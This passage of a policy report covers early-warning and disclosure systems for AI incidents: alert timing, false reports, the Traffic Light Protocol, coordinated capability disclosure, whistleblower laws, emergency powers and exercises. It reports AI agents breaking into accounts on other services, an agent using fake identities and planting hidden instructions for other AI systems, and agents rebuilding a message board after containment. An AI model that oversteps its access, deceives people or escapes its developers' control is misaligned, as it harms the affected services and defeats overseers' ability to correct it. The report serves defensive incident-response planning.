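These are reasons to send an unverified alert early, as long as the office states how likely the danger is, what it has checked and when it will send the next update. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July was a good example. The company said that an AI agent had broken in, that it did not know which model was responsible, and that it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, a precaution that takes little effort.

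Early notices should keep observations apart from explanations, because explanations change more. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs and concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness had contributed. The reported facts about the break-ins mostly held up. The known extent of an incident can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had entered four accounts on four services. The office should therefore send an update at the promised time even if it has nothing new to report, and withdraw a mistaken alert as widely as it sent it.

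### Alerts sent in bad faith

A system that acts on unverified alerts is also open to abuse. A company could try to delay a competitor's release with a false alarm, a government could try to discredit another country's models, and an attacker could try to frighten a utility into shutting down. Someone could also send hundreds of plausible reports to hide a real one.

A convincing fake is easy to make. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn about doctored screenshots, and consider conversations shared through a chatbot company's own links much more reliable because users cannot edit them. The number of people making a claim is also poor evidence, since the AI agent that used fake identities in the UK test could just as easily have invented witnesses. That agent also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find and carry out. Incoming reports could contain similar instructions, so an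 AI model that sorts them should not be able to close a case or send an alert by itself.

The best defence against an invented report is to ask for details that an outsider could not know and a third party can confirm, such as the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The office should also ask the accused developer to give its account within an hour or two, but the developer should not be able to block the alert. If the evidence is still weak, the office can describe the danger and an easy precaution in the first notice without naming the developer, so a rival would gain little from inventing the report. Before recommending a shutdown, the office should get confirmation from a source that the original reporter did not choose.

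## Protecting reporters and controlling who sees an alert

An alert is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it, but every new reader can also misuse it. In the invented pump case, a full description of how to get past the model's safeguards would help other developers block the technique and help criminals copy it. It might also show competitors how the developer tests its models. If an intelligence agency had supplied part of the evidence, the wording could reveal its source. A regulator, or a utility whose pumps had failed, might later use the alert as evidence in court. Even an accurate report can harm whoever makes it. When South Africa reported Omicron, other countries responded with travel bans.

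Limiting who reads an alert reduces most of these dangers. It does little about liability, so reporters also need legal protection.

### Disclosure in stages

Software companies have long faced the same problem with security flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker has a fixed period to repair it before the researcher publishes. Without a deadline, a slow company could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and arrange a common publication date.

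Microsoft researchers have used this method for an AI danger in biology. In 2023 they found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order no longer recognised them. They told the US government and the software's makers, who spent months updating it. The researchers published the work only in October 2025, and left the most sensitive data with a separate biosecurity organisation, which releases it to researchers it has vetted. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

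The problem in that case could be fixed, though imperfectly, but many dangerous AI abilities cannot be removed because they are part of what makes the model useful. A developer can add filters or withdraw the model only until people download its weights. After that, staged disclosure only gives defenders time to prepare.

### Marking who may read a message

People who receive an alert need to know whom they may pass it to. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely than it allows has to ask the sender.

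| Label | Who may read the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels work across borders because nobody needs a security clearance to use them. But they are a convention, and a recipient who ignores one mainly risks being left out of future sharing. They also don't require encryption or limit what a reader may do with the information.

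A label can also be too strict. If the pump alert is marked RED, the duty officer in the third country is not allowed to tell the water utilities about it. The sender should therefore write two messages, a detailed one marked RED and a short one, marked GREEN or CLEAR, that contains only the precaution. Intelligence agencies do something similar with "tear lines", which separate the secret part of a report from a version that more people can read. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) considers tear lines essential for a proposed US centre where officials and AI companies would exchange classified warnings, because few company employees will ever have security clearances.

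### Hiding names and publishing later

A neutral clearinghouse lets competitors exchange warnings without dealing with one another directly. Hersman suggests anonymising and combining companies' data inside the centre, which would also reduce competition-law risks. Removing names protects a frontier developer much less than it protects a pilot, who is one of hundreds of thousands. In an exchange among six companies, each recipient has only five possible senders to consider, and the technical details may point to one of them. An urgent alert must often name the affected model anyway so that the utilities can tell whether they use it, but the clearinghouse can still hide who found the problem.

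Secrecy should also end on a set date. Otherwise, outsiders would never learn whether the system worked, and a developer could hide an embarrassing case. The clearinghouse could publish a summary of each alert after, say, 90 days, giving the kind of danger, the dates and what recipients did, but not the method. If the danger remained, a reviewer independent of the developer could extend the delay for another fixed period. Even a vague summary carries some risk, because attackers can learn from it that an ability exists and is worth looking for.

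### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The most detailed plan for combining these tools comes from O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, who interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. "Dual-use" here describes abilities that could seriously threaten security or public safety, though some also help defenders. The plan adapts vulnerability disclosure to these abilities and uses the three roles that Mehta later adopted:

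1. **A finder discovers the ability.** Finders include developers' own staff, contracted evaluators, government testers and independent researchers.
2. **The finder reports it.** Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to report. Anyone else could report voluntarily through a standard online form, and employees could go around their employer through a protected channel.
3. **A coordinator sorts the report.** This would be an office in the US government that receives reports, judges their importance and decides which kind of danger each one describes.
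4. **The coordinator alerts a working group.** Each group would cover one kind of danger under a lead agency, such as the health department for biological weapons. No existing agency clearly covers AI systems acting on their own, so the coordinator would lead that group itself.
5. **Defenders check the finding and respond.** They include agencies, AI developers, cloud companies and DNA synthesis companies. Threats of hundreds of deaths would go to the president and the National Security Council.

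O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is about $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one report prevents a serious attack.

A report would identify the model and list the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which competitors or spies might want to steal. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but the coordinator's files could still help an attacker, because whoever checks the finding also needs the exact prompts and settings. The coordinator should send those to the checking team separately and keep them out of the report that goes to the working group.

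The plan also addresses the reasons finders stay silent. Companies fear leaks and regulators. Some researchers could break the law by confirming a danger, for example by making a banned substance to show that a model's recipe works. Users could face prosecution if a model worked out nuclear secrets for them. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, expect such barriers to lead either to no disclosure or to premature publication, such as a researcher posting details of a dangerous hacking ability online.

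O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with a scenario in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model can attack critical infrastructure by itself. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which confirms the result. The developer tightens its security, and agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in American infrastructure. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

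O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a confidential alert helps defenders only if attackers don't know about the dangerous ability or can't get a model that has it. If a developer has already released the weights and somebody has posted the discovery online, the alert gives defenders no head start.

The United States has adopted only fragments of this design. The mandatory route would have built on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's law mostly covers incidents rather than newly found capabilities, as will New York's when it takes effect. In June 2026, a member of the House introduced a bill that would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A Senate bill of July 2026 would create a voluntary system for reporting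 AI safety incidents (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The United States still has no federal coordinator with the duties that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

### What changes at a border

O'Brien and colleagues designed a system for one country and left international sharing for later research. Sharing an alert with other countries raises four problems.

Sending an alert abroad may be illegal. Hersman points out that export-control laws restrict information that could help someone build weapons. A laboratory that sent such a finding abroad could face civil or criminal penalties, so it may be safer staying silent. Since an export licence can't be obtained within an hour, governments would need to license a standard alert form in advance.

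Countries can also impose conflicting duties. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as is normal in software security. Chinese rules also called for the company to report flaws to the industry ministry, which suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud because it had not done so promptly.

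Someone who receives an alert may prefer to exploit the danger rather than remove it. The US National Security Agency knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. It told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many computers still lacked it in May, when the WannaCry ransomware used the tool to spread worldwide and disrupted British hospitals. An intelligence service that received an AI alert would face the same temptation. The office that receives alerts should therefore be separate from any agency that carries out attacks, and the first message should explain what precaution to take without revealing how to exploit the danger.

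Finally, legal protection normally applies only in the country that grants it. A US promise not to punish a company for what it reports would not bind a French regulator who received the same alert. Participating countries would have to agree to give foreign alerts at least as much protection as domestic ones.

### Warnings between developers

Developers can warn one another without waiting for governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, runs a channel for such warnings. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may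 use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their own models or improve their safeguards, a limit that the Traffic Light Protocol does not impose.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes exchanges of security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which the Forum says have helped members improve their safeguards. It gives no figures on how many warnings members sent or how quickly. The summer's incidents suggest that the channel does not yet provide dependable warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, but Anthropic began to search its records for similar break-ins only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own.

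Other exchanges are starting. By September, OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). A group that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange for information on threats from AI agents, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Overlapping exchanges could reach more companies, but they would make it easier for each to assume that another had passed on the warning.

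Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, because companies that discuss their plans can also agree to raise prices or hold back products. US regulators stated in 2014 that sharing cyber threat information would not normally be a problem, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly protected it. But Congress has struggled to agree on a long-term renewal of that law, ArcaMax reports. O'Brien and colleagues say that news of a model's abilities may be more commercially sensitive than news of a hacker. An alert that says "Test your models for this ability" would give rivals what they need for safety while revealing much less about the sender's plans than "Our next model, due in March, can do this," which would disclose a product launch.

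In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to protect such exchanges. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), as summarized by Schiff's office, would let companies share information about AI security risks, such as attempts by adversaries to steal American models or turn them into weapons. Companies would have to prove that they qualified for the protection and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. The summary's examples concern adversaries, so the bill less clearly fits a warning that a company's own agent has escaped from a test.

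Lawyers disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the bill would stop legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replies that existing law already allows more cooperation than the debate suggests. Officials are suspicious of the companies' motives. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

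Ferguson and the administration objected to a broad exemption that would let companies slow down development together. An alert system needs much less, because the sender only reports a danger and each recipient decides alone whether to delay a product. A clearinghouse could keep those decisions independent by removing prices, release dates and business plans from every message, and could ask competition authorities to approve the standard alert form in advance. It would need approval in Europe too, since an American exemption does not bind the European Commission.

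### What aviation offers people who report

US pilots and air traffic controllers routinely report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for most of the system.

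A reporter describes the event on a form and writes their name and telephone number on a separate strip. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots or controllers, may call to ask for details. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter as proof of the report, and remove identifying details from the account. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the people who can fix it. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total.

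The regulator cannot use these reports as evidence to punish the people who sent them. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension when the reporter meets certain conditions. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the reporter must have filed within ten days of the mistake or of learning about it, and must have had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a pilot's lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

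The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers much less protection. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but regulators can still investigate the facts in the report and fine the company. That rule alone would give a lawyer little reason to recommend an optional report.

US developers also have a recent reason to worry about what officials might do with a finding. On 12 June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and the company could not restore them until 30 June. According to Hersman, Anthropic disputed the decision and described the cause as a narrow jailbreak. Hersman recommends a firewall that would keep shared information from being used for punitive regulation and law enforcement. The firewall should prevent fines based on what a company reports, but still let the government temporarily restrict a dangerous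 model in an emergency to protect the public.

### Would protection shelter negligence?

Protecting companies from penalties when they report a problem could make them less careful, particularly if lawmakers copied the aviation rules without changing them. A pilot who descends too early gains nothing from the mistake and may die of it. But a company can save millions by skipping a safety test, and it would have less reason to run the test if a later report protected it from any penalty. The number of aviation reports shows that pilots value the protection, but not how many of the reports made flying safer.

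A company should therefore get narrower protection than a pilot. A regulator could promise not to use the alert as evidence against the company and to reduce penalties for a prompt, complete report, but it could still establish the same facts from logs and witnesses. People who suffered harm could still sue. The protection would not cover a danger that managers knew about and ignored, or a company that repeatedly reported the same failure without fixing it. Under these rules, Anthropic could have reported the gap in its biological filters without the report being used as evidence against it, but it would still have had to explain why the gap lasted eleven months.

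The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies would share fewer problems with each other if doing so automatically created a duty to report them to a regulator. It would also prefer near misses to go through voluntary channels. The concern about sharing is reasonable, but the Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, and its approach could let them keep serious events from regulators. A rule would prevent this by stating that telling other developers about an event neither creates a legal duty to report it nor removes an existing one.

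The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, which makes sense for a final report but not for a first notice.

### Channels for whistleblowers

Protection for companies does not help an employee whose company has decided to say nothing. In the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, signed on 9 November 2026, governments committed to offering "secure and confidential channels" for employees and others with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks, according to the Government of the Netherlands. Under the declaration, these people should not have to fear legal or professional retaliation. The developers that signed only recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. The declaration is not a law, so an employee who loses their job can't rely on it in court.

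The EU and California do have laws that protect AI whistleblowers.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
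| Whom they may tell | The company or the authorities; the public, if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate |
| Help against retaliation | The employer must prove that a dismissal had another cause | Courts can stop the retaliation and make the employer pay legal costs |

The EU protects more people than California does, but California protects warnings about some dangers that break no law. In Europe, an engineer who discovers an alarming new ability in an AI model may have no breach to report. In California, a software developer with the same evidence may not be protected by SB 53 because of their job, although the state's general whistleblower law still covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 probably doesn't protect outside evaluators who work inside a company either,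 because they are not its employees.

Neither law was designed for emergencies. California's law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and update the reporter every month. In the EU, an authority normally has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. An alert office would need to accept the same disclosures through a line staffed 24 hours a day.

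An employee in a country without such laws has fewer options. If possible, they should first speak to a lawyer, because copying documents or contacting a foreign authority can be a crime in some countries. Keeping a dated private note of what happened is usually safer than taking files, and the employee should never take model weights or working attack code. If the company offers its model in Europe, the employee can report anonymously through the EU AI Office's online whistleblower tool. The EU can investigate the company but can't easily protect a worker in another country from dismissal.

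The employee could also ask a trusted reporter, such as an independent evaluator, to pass on the warning. An international system could make reporting safer by giving each anonymous reporter a code and an online mailbox, so that officials could ask questions without learning the reporter's identity. But if only four people saw a test result, an alert that mentions it could still let their employer narrow the source to those four. The office should therefore try to confirm the danger from other evidence and base the alert on that evidence.

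### One biological finding and its audiences

O'Brien and colleagues also describe a scenario in which academic researchers testing an unreleased AI tool for designing biological molecules find that it can produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. Some designs look so unlike known threats that DNA synthesis companies' screening might not detect an order for them. O'Brien and colleagues follow the case through US agencies. The timetable below is an invented international version.

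| When | Who receives it | What they receive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | The tool's developer and the researchers' national office | The full finding, including how the researchers obtained it | RED |
| The same day | One qualified laboratory or institute | Access to the tool and the exact settings, so that it can check the result | RED |
| Within 24 hours | DNA synthesis companies | A warning that screening may miss some orders, and advice on which orders to check by hand | AMBER+STRICT |
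| Within 24 hours | National contact points in other countries | The kind of danger, the confidence in the evidence and the same precaution | AMBER |
| Within two days | Makers of screening software | The minimum data they need to build and test an update | RED |
| Within a week | Developers of similar tools | A safe way to test whether their tools have the same ability | AMBER+STRICT |
| After 90 days | The public | A summary with the dates and the response, but no designs or method | CLEAR |

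The DNA synthesis companies hear about the danger before anyone has confirmed it because checking some orders by hand for a few days adds little work. They don't need the designs, and an employee who saw them could leak them. The makers of screening software do need some of the design data, so the office sends it to a few named people. The contact points receive an AMBER message because FIRST lets national teams pass such messages to the organisations they serve. A health ministry could therefore warn a DNA synthesis company that didn't receive the first message.

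The developer can delay the tool's release and restrict who may use it, but it cannot veto the other messages. The researchers can publish a paper once the update is in use, as Microsoft's researchers did, so they have less reason to publish early. If the update is late, an independent reviewer can extend the delay by 30 days, and the office announces that a case is still open.

If somebody posts the method online on the third day, the timetable no longer applies, because attackers have the information and continued secrecy would mainly keep it from defenders. The office should then send the precaution to everyone at once, so it should have a public version ready from the first day.

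## Turning an alert into action and testing the system

On 26 December 2004, scientists at a tsunami warning centre in Hawaii located a huge earthquake off Sumatra within 15 minutes. About an hour after it struck, they warned that there might be a tsunami near the epicentre. But the warning centre served the Pacific, so its staff had no list of officials to call around the Indian Ocean, and the countries there had no plan for clearing their beaches. The waves reached Sri Lanka and India about two hours after the earthquake and killed roughly 50,000 people there.

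People who receive an AI alert would lose time if they had to invent a response after it arrived. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes senior officials who faced a simulated wave of AI-enabled attacks without an agreed test for when it became a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. There is also very little research on what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

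### Who has to act

The table shows one way to divide the work for three kinds of alert. Each time limit starts when the body it applies to learns of the danger. The limits are suggestions, not existing law.

| Who acts | Stolen model weights | AI-run cyberattack in progress | Agent outside its developer's control | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cut the connection and replace access keys within 15 minutes | Suspend the accounts behind the attack within 1 hour | Stop the agent and cancel its access keys within 15 minutes | Ownership of its own systems |
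| Cloud provider | Look for copies on its machines and freeze them within 4 hours | Suspend the attacking customer within 1 hour | Isolate the machines the agent has used within 1 hour | Contracts; often a court order to search customers' data |
| Cyber response team | Send other networks the traces of the theft within 4 hours | Warn likely victims within 1 hour | Warn likely victims within 1 hour | Mostly advice, with little power over private companies |
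| Regulator | Tell other agencies what the model can do within 24 hours | Order restrictions within 24 hours if the developer refuses to act | Check the containment before the agent runs again | AI law, where it exists |
| Foreign government | Preserve evidence and start seizing servers within 24 hours | Warn its own utilities within 4 hours | Search its networks for copies within 4 hours | Its own criminal and infrastructure law |

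A developer has little time to stop a theft of model weights because it must act before the copying finishes. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. If the developer cuts the connection after an hour, the thief has less than half the file, which is probably of little use. Once the thief has the whole file, nobody can recall it, and all that remains is to prepare for misuse.

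In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the US government's voluntary advice on agents outside their developer's control. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls, but not attacks that a criminal orders an agent to carry out. It advises companies to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automate the enforcement, and build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. It also recommends a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has reached them.

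The guidance tells companies to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. This might have stopped OpenAI's agents from rebuilding their message board before the Hugging Face break-in. NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale for future work, so two companies could still respond very differently to the same event.

An alert does not always require shutting down the whole model. The World Internet Conference also lists human takeover, reduced functions and a return to an earlier version as options. In February 2024, for example, Google paused only Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a problem with that feature. Narrow measures disrupt users less, so a developer can take them on weaker evidence.

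### Legal powers to stop a model

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers, as it can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But these powers are designed for models on the market, so they fit poorly when the danger comes from an unreleased model inside the company. Withdrawing a product also does nothing about a stolen copy. The procedure takes far longer than an hour, so it is mainly useful against a developer that won't act on its own.

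California's frontier AI law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law gives officials emergency power to switch off a model. The federal government forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, but Congress has not passed a law specifying when the government may do this, what evidence it needs or how quickly a company can appeal. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service for a serious breach of the rules.

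Authorities can use general criminal law to act on computers that AI law does not cover. In April 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of private email servers without first asking the owners. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each member country to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day and lets members ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. More than 70 countries have joined, but China and Russia have not. A member can use the treaty to request help with a server in another country, but the treaty does not allow it to shut that server down itself.

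Developers and cloud companies can therefore act fastest, because they can intervene in their own systems without going through a court or ministry. Governments could make this more reliable by requiring an emergency clause in large cloud contracts. The clause would let the provider isolate the customer's machines for, say, 24 hours after a confirmed alert. The provider would then have less reason to fear a lawsuit if the alert turned out to be false. The developers' shutdown commitment in the Paris Call is voluntary, so it cannot replace such a clause.

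### A three-phase incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* contains the most complete proposal for a national response. The proposal is designed for US law and modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

In the preparatory phase, before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer discovers that somebody is using the model to prepare an attack on an electricity substation, the claim looks false and the developer has to report the incident,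 even if the power supply hasn't been disrupted.

This definition saves time because the developer has done much of the thinking before the emergency. It also encourages companies to claim as little as possible, since a claim they never made cannot fail. The paper suggests letting the government review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but the paper does not specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. Companies and regulators would probably argue about that.

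In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, or at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates any emergency containment. After an attack on the electricity grid, for example, it would bring together grid companies and other agencies to restore power. Past responses have varied a lot in speed. US aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within about an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, while Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours into the Three Mile Island accident.

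The "hardening defenses" phase begins once the immediate danger has passed. The agency can examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause, then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The nuclear operators' association had less power after the Blayais flood, when it could only share the lesson. The process may still be slow. US regulators took until 1980 to issue new fire rules after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant.

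The regime covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not have applied to the summer's incidents with unreleased models. According to the paper, developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. Congress has not enacted anything like it.

### From Venice to Beijing

In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* records their call for international agreements on emergency preparedness. Under these agreements, national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting "tripwires" that trigger action, and writing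 contingency plans.

Governments have since adopted several of these ideas separately. The EU, California and New York have passed or begun to apply incident-reporting rules, and the Paris Call of November 2026 commits its signatories to early warning. It is hard to tell how much the Venice statement contributed. No agreement yet binds countries to a shared contingency plan, which would matter most in the first hours of an emergency.

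China has done more than most countries to include AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for AI early warning and emergency response systems.

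Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for danger and issuing warnings, rescuing people and limiting harm, and rebuilding. In September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

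One advantage of this approach is that local officials already know the four phases from floods and epidemics. But the guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They propose that regulators require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to safeguards for each level of ability. In an emergency, developers would suspend access to a dangerous model, including internal access, and computing companies would cut off the hardware a runaway model needed.

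The Chinese system faced an early test in 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. The national cyber response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They could act quickly partly because the state controls those organizations. They would find it harder to remove an open-source program from millions of private computers, or from computers abroad.

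### From a phone call to a full exercise

An office can test an alert system in three ways, which differ widely in cost. The cheapest is a contact check, in which someone calls every national contact point at an unannounced hour and counts how many give a proper answer within, say, 30 minutes. If 30 countries each answered 95% of the time, independently, all of them would answer in only about 21% of checks (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Failures are therefore normal, and the office should repeat the check every month or two and report which numbers did not work.

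In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis together. This reveals gaps in authority and plans, but it doesn't test whether the communication systems work. In a full exercise, governments and companies use their real offices, staff and message systems at the speed of a real emergency. They mark every message as part of the exercise and give every player a code word to use if a real emergency begins during it.

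The IAEA's three levels of exercise make up its ConvEx series, named after the conventions on nuclear notification and assistance. The agency runs the small tests often and a full exercise every three to five years. Hosts of the full exercise have included France, Mexico, Morocco, Hungary, the United Arab Emirates and Romania, which has hosted it twice. Most of the full exercises simulated a reactor accident, but Morocco's in 2013 involved a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material.

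AI exercises could also vary the host and scenario, because a system tested only on cyberattacks may not work for a biological danger. But full AI exercises should be more frequent, probably every year, because the models, the leading developers and many of the duty officers would change over four years.

### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

Starting in spring 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, ran four tabletop exercises on an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots and infrastructure, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

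The players wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China had attacked, but to work with China quickly to lock down networks if an AI agent was responsible, and they could hardly do both. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. An alert office could list such steps in advance, so that recipients can act before the culprit is identified.

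Every group found that the US government could do little to shut down selected machines, such as delivery robots or pumps, without help from their manufacturers, some of which are foreign. Every group also wanted a back channel to China set up before a crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the agent would probably have compromised the telephone network, so an alert system also needs a way to communicate that doesn't rely on ordinary networks.

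Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official among 12 participants. The four groups still agreed on the need for shutdown plans and contact with China, which makes those findings more convincing.

The European exercises had more senior players. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had backed and funded. Acting against its developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. The ministers also had no independent way to judge the model's risks,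 so they had to rely on the developer's assessment.

In the second half, another developer released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The government then lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer, because anyone could run the new model. Officials turned to protecting infrastructure, but nobody had assessed which systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks. Shamir and colleagues also report that participants found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings, and that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

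Exercises like these test what leaders would want to do, but not detection or the delivery of messages, because organisers brief the players on the crisis. Earlier American exercises were closer to working practice. Starting in 2024, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* brought together government, industry and international participants, and the second exercise tested a draft handbook for sharing information about AI security incidents.

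Financial authorities may be the first to hold a large cross-border exercise on an AI attack. The G7's cyber experts finished a cross-border exercise for the financial sector on 18 May 2026, but the Bank of Canada's announcement, *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), does not mention an AI scenario. In October, Japan's finance minister said the G7 would hold joint exercises on AI-driven attacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The official communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, said only that ministers had discussed the effect of frontier AI on cyber risks and how to strengthen their collective preparedness.

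### What 7-1-7 measures

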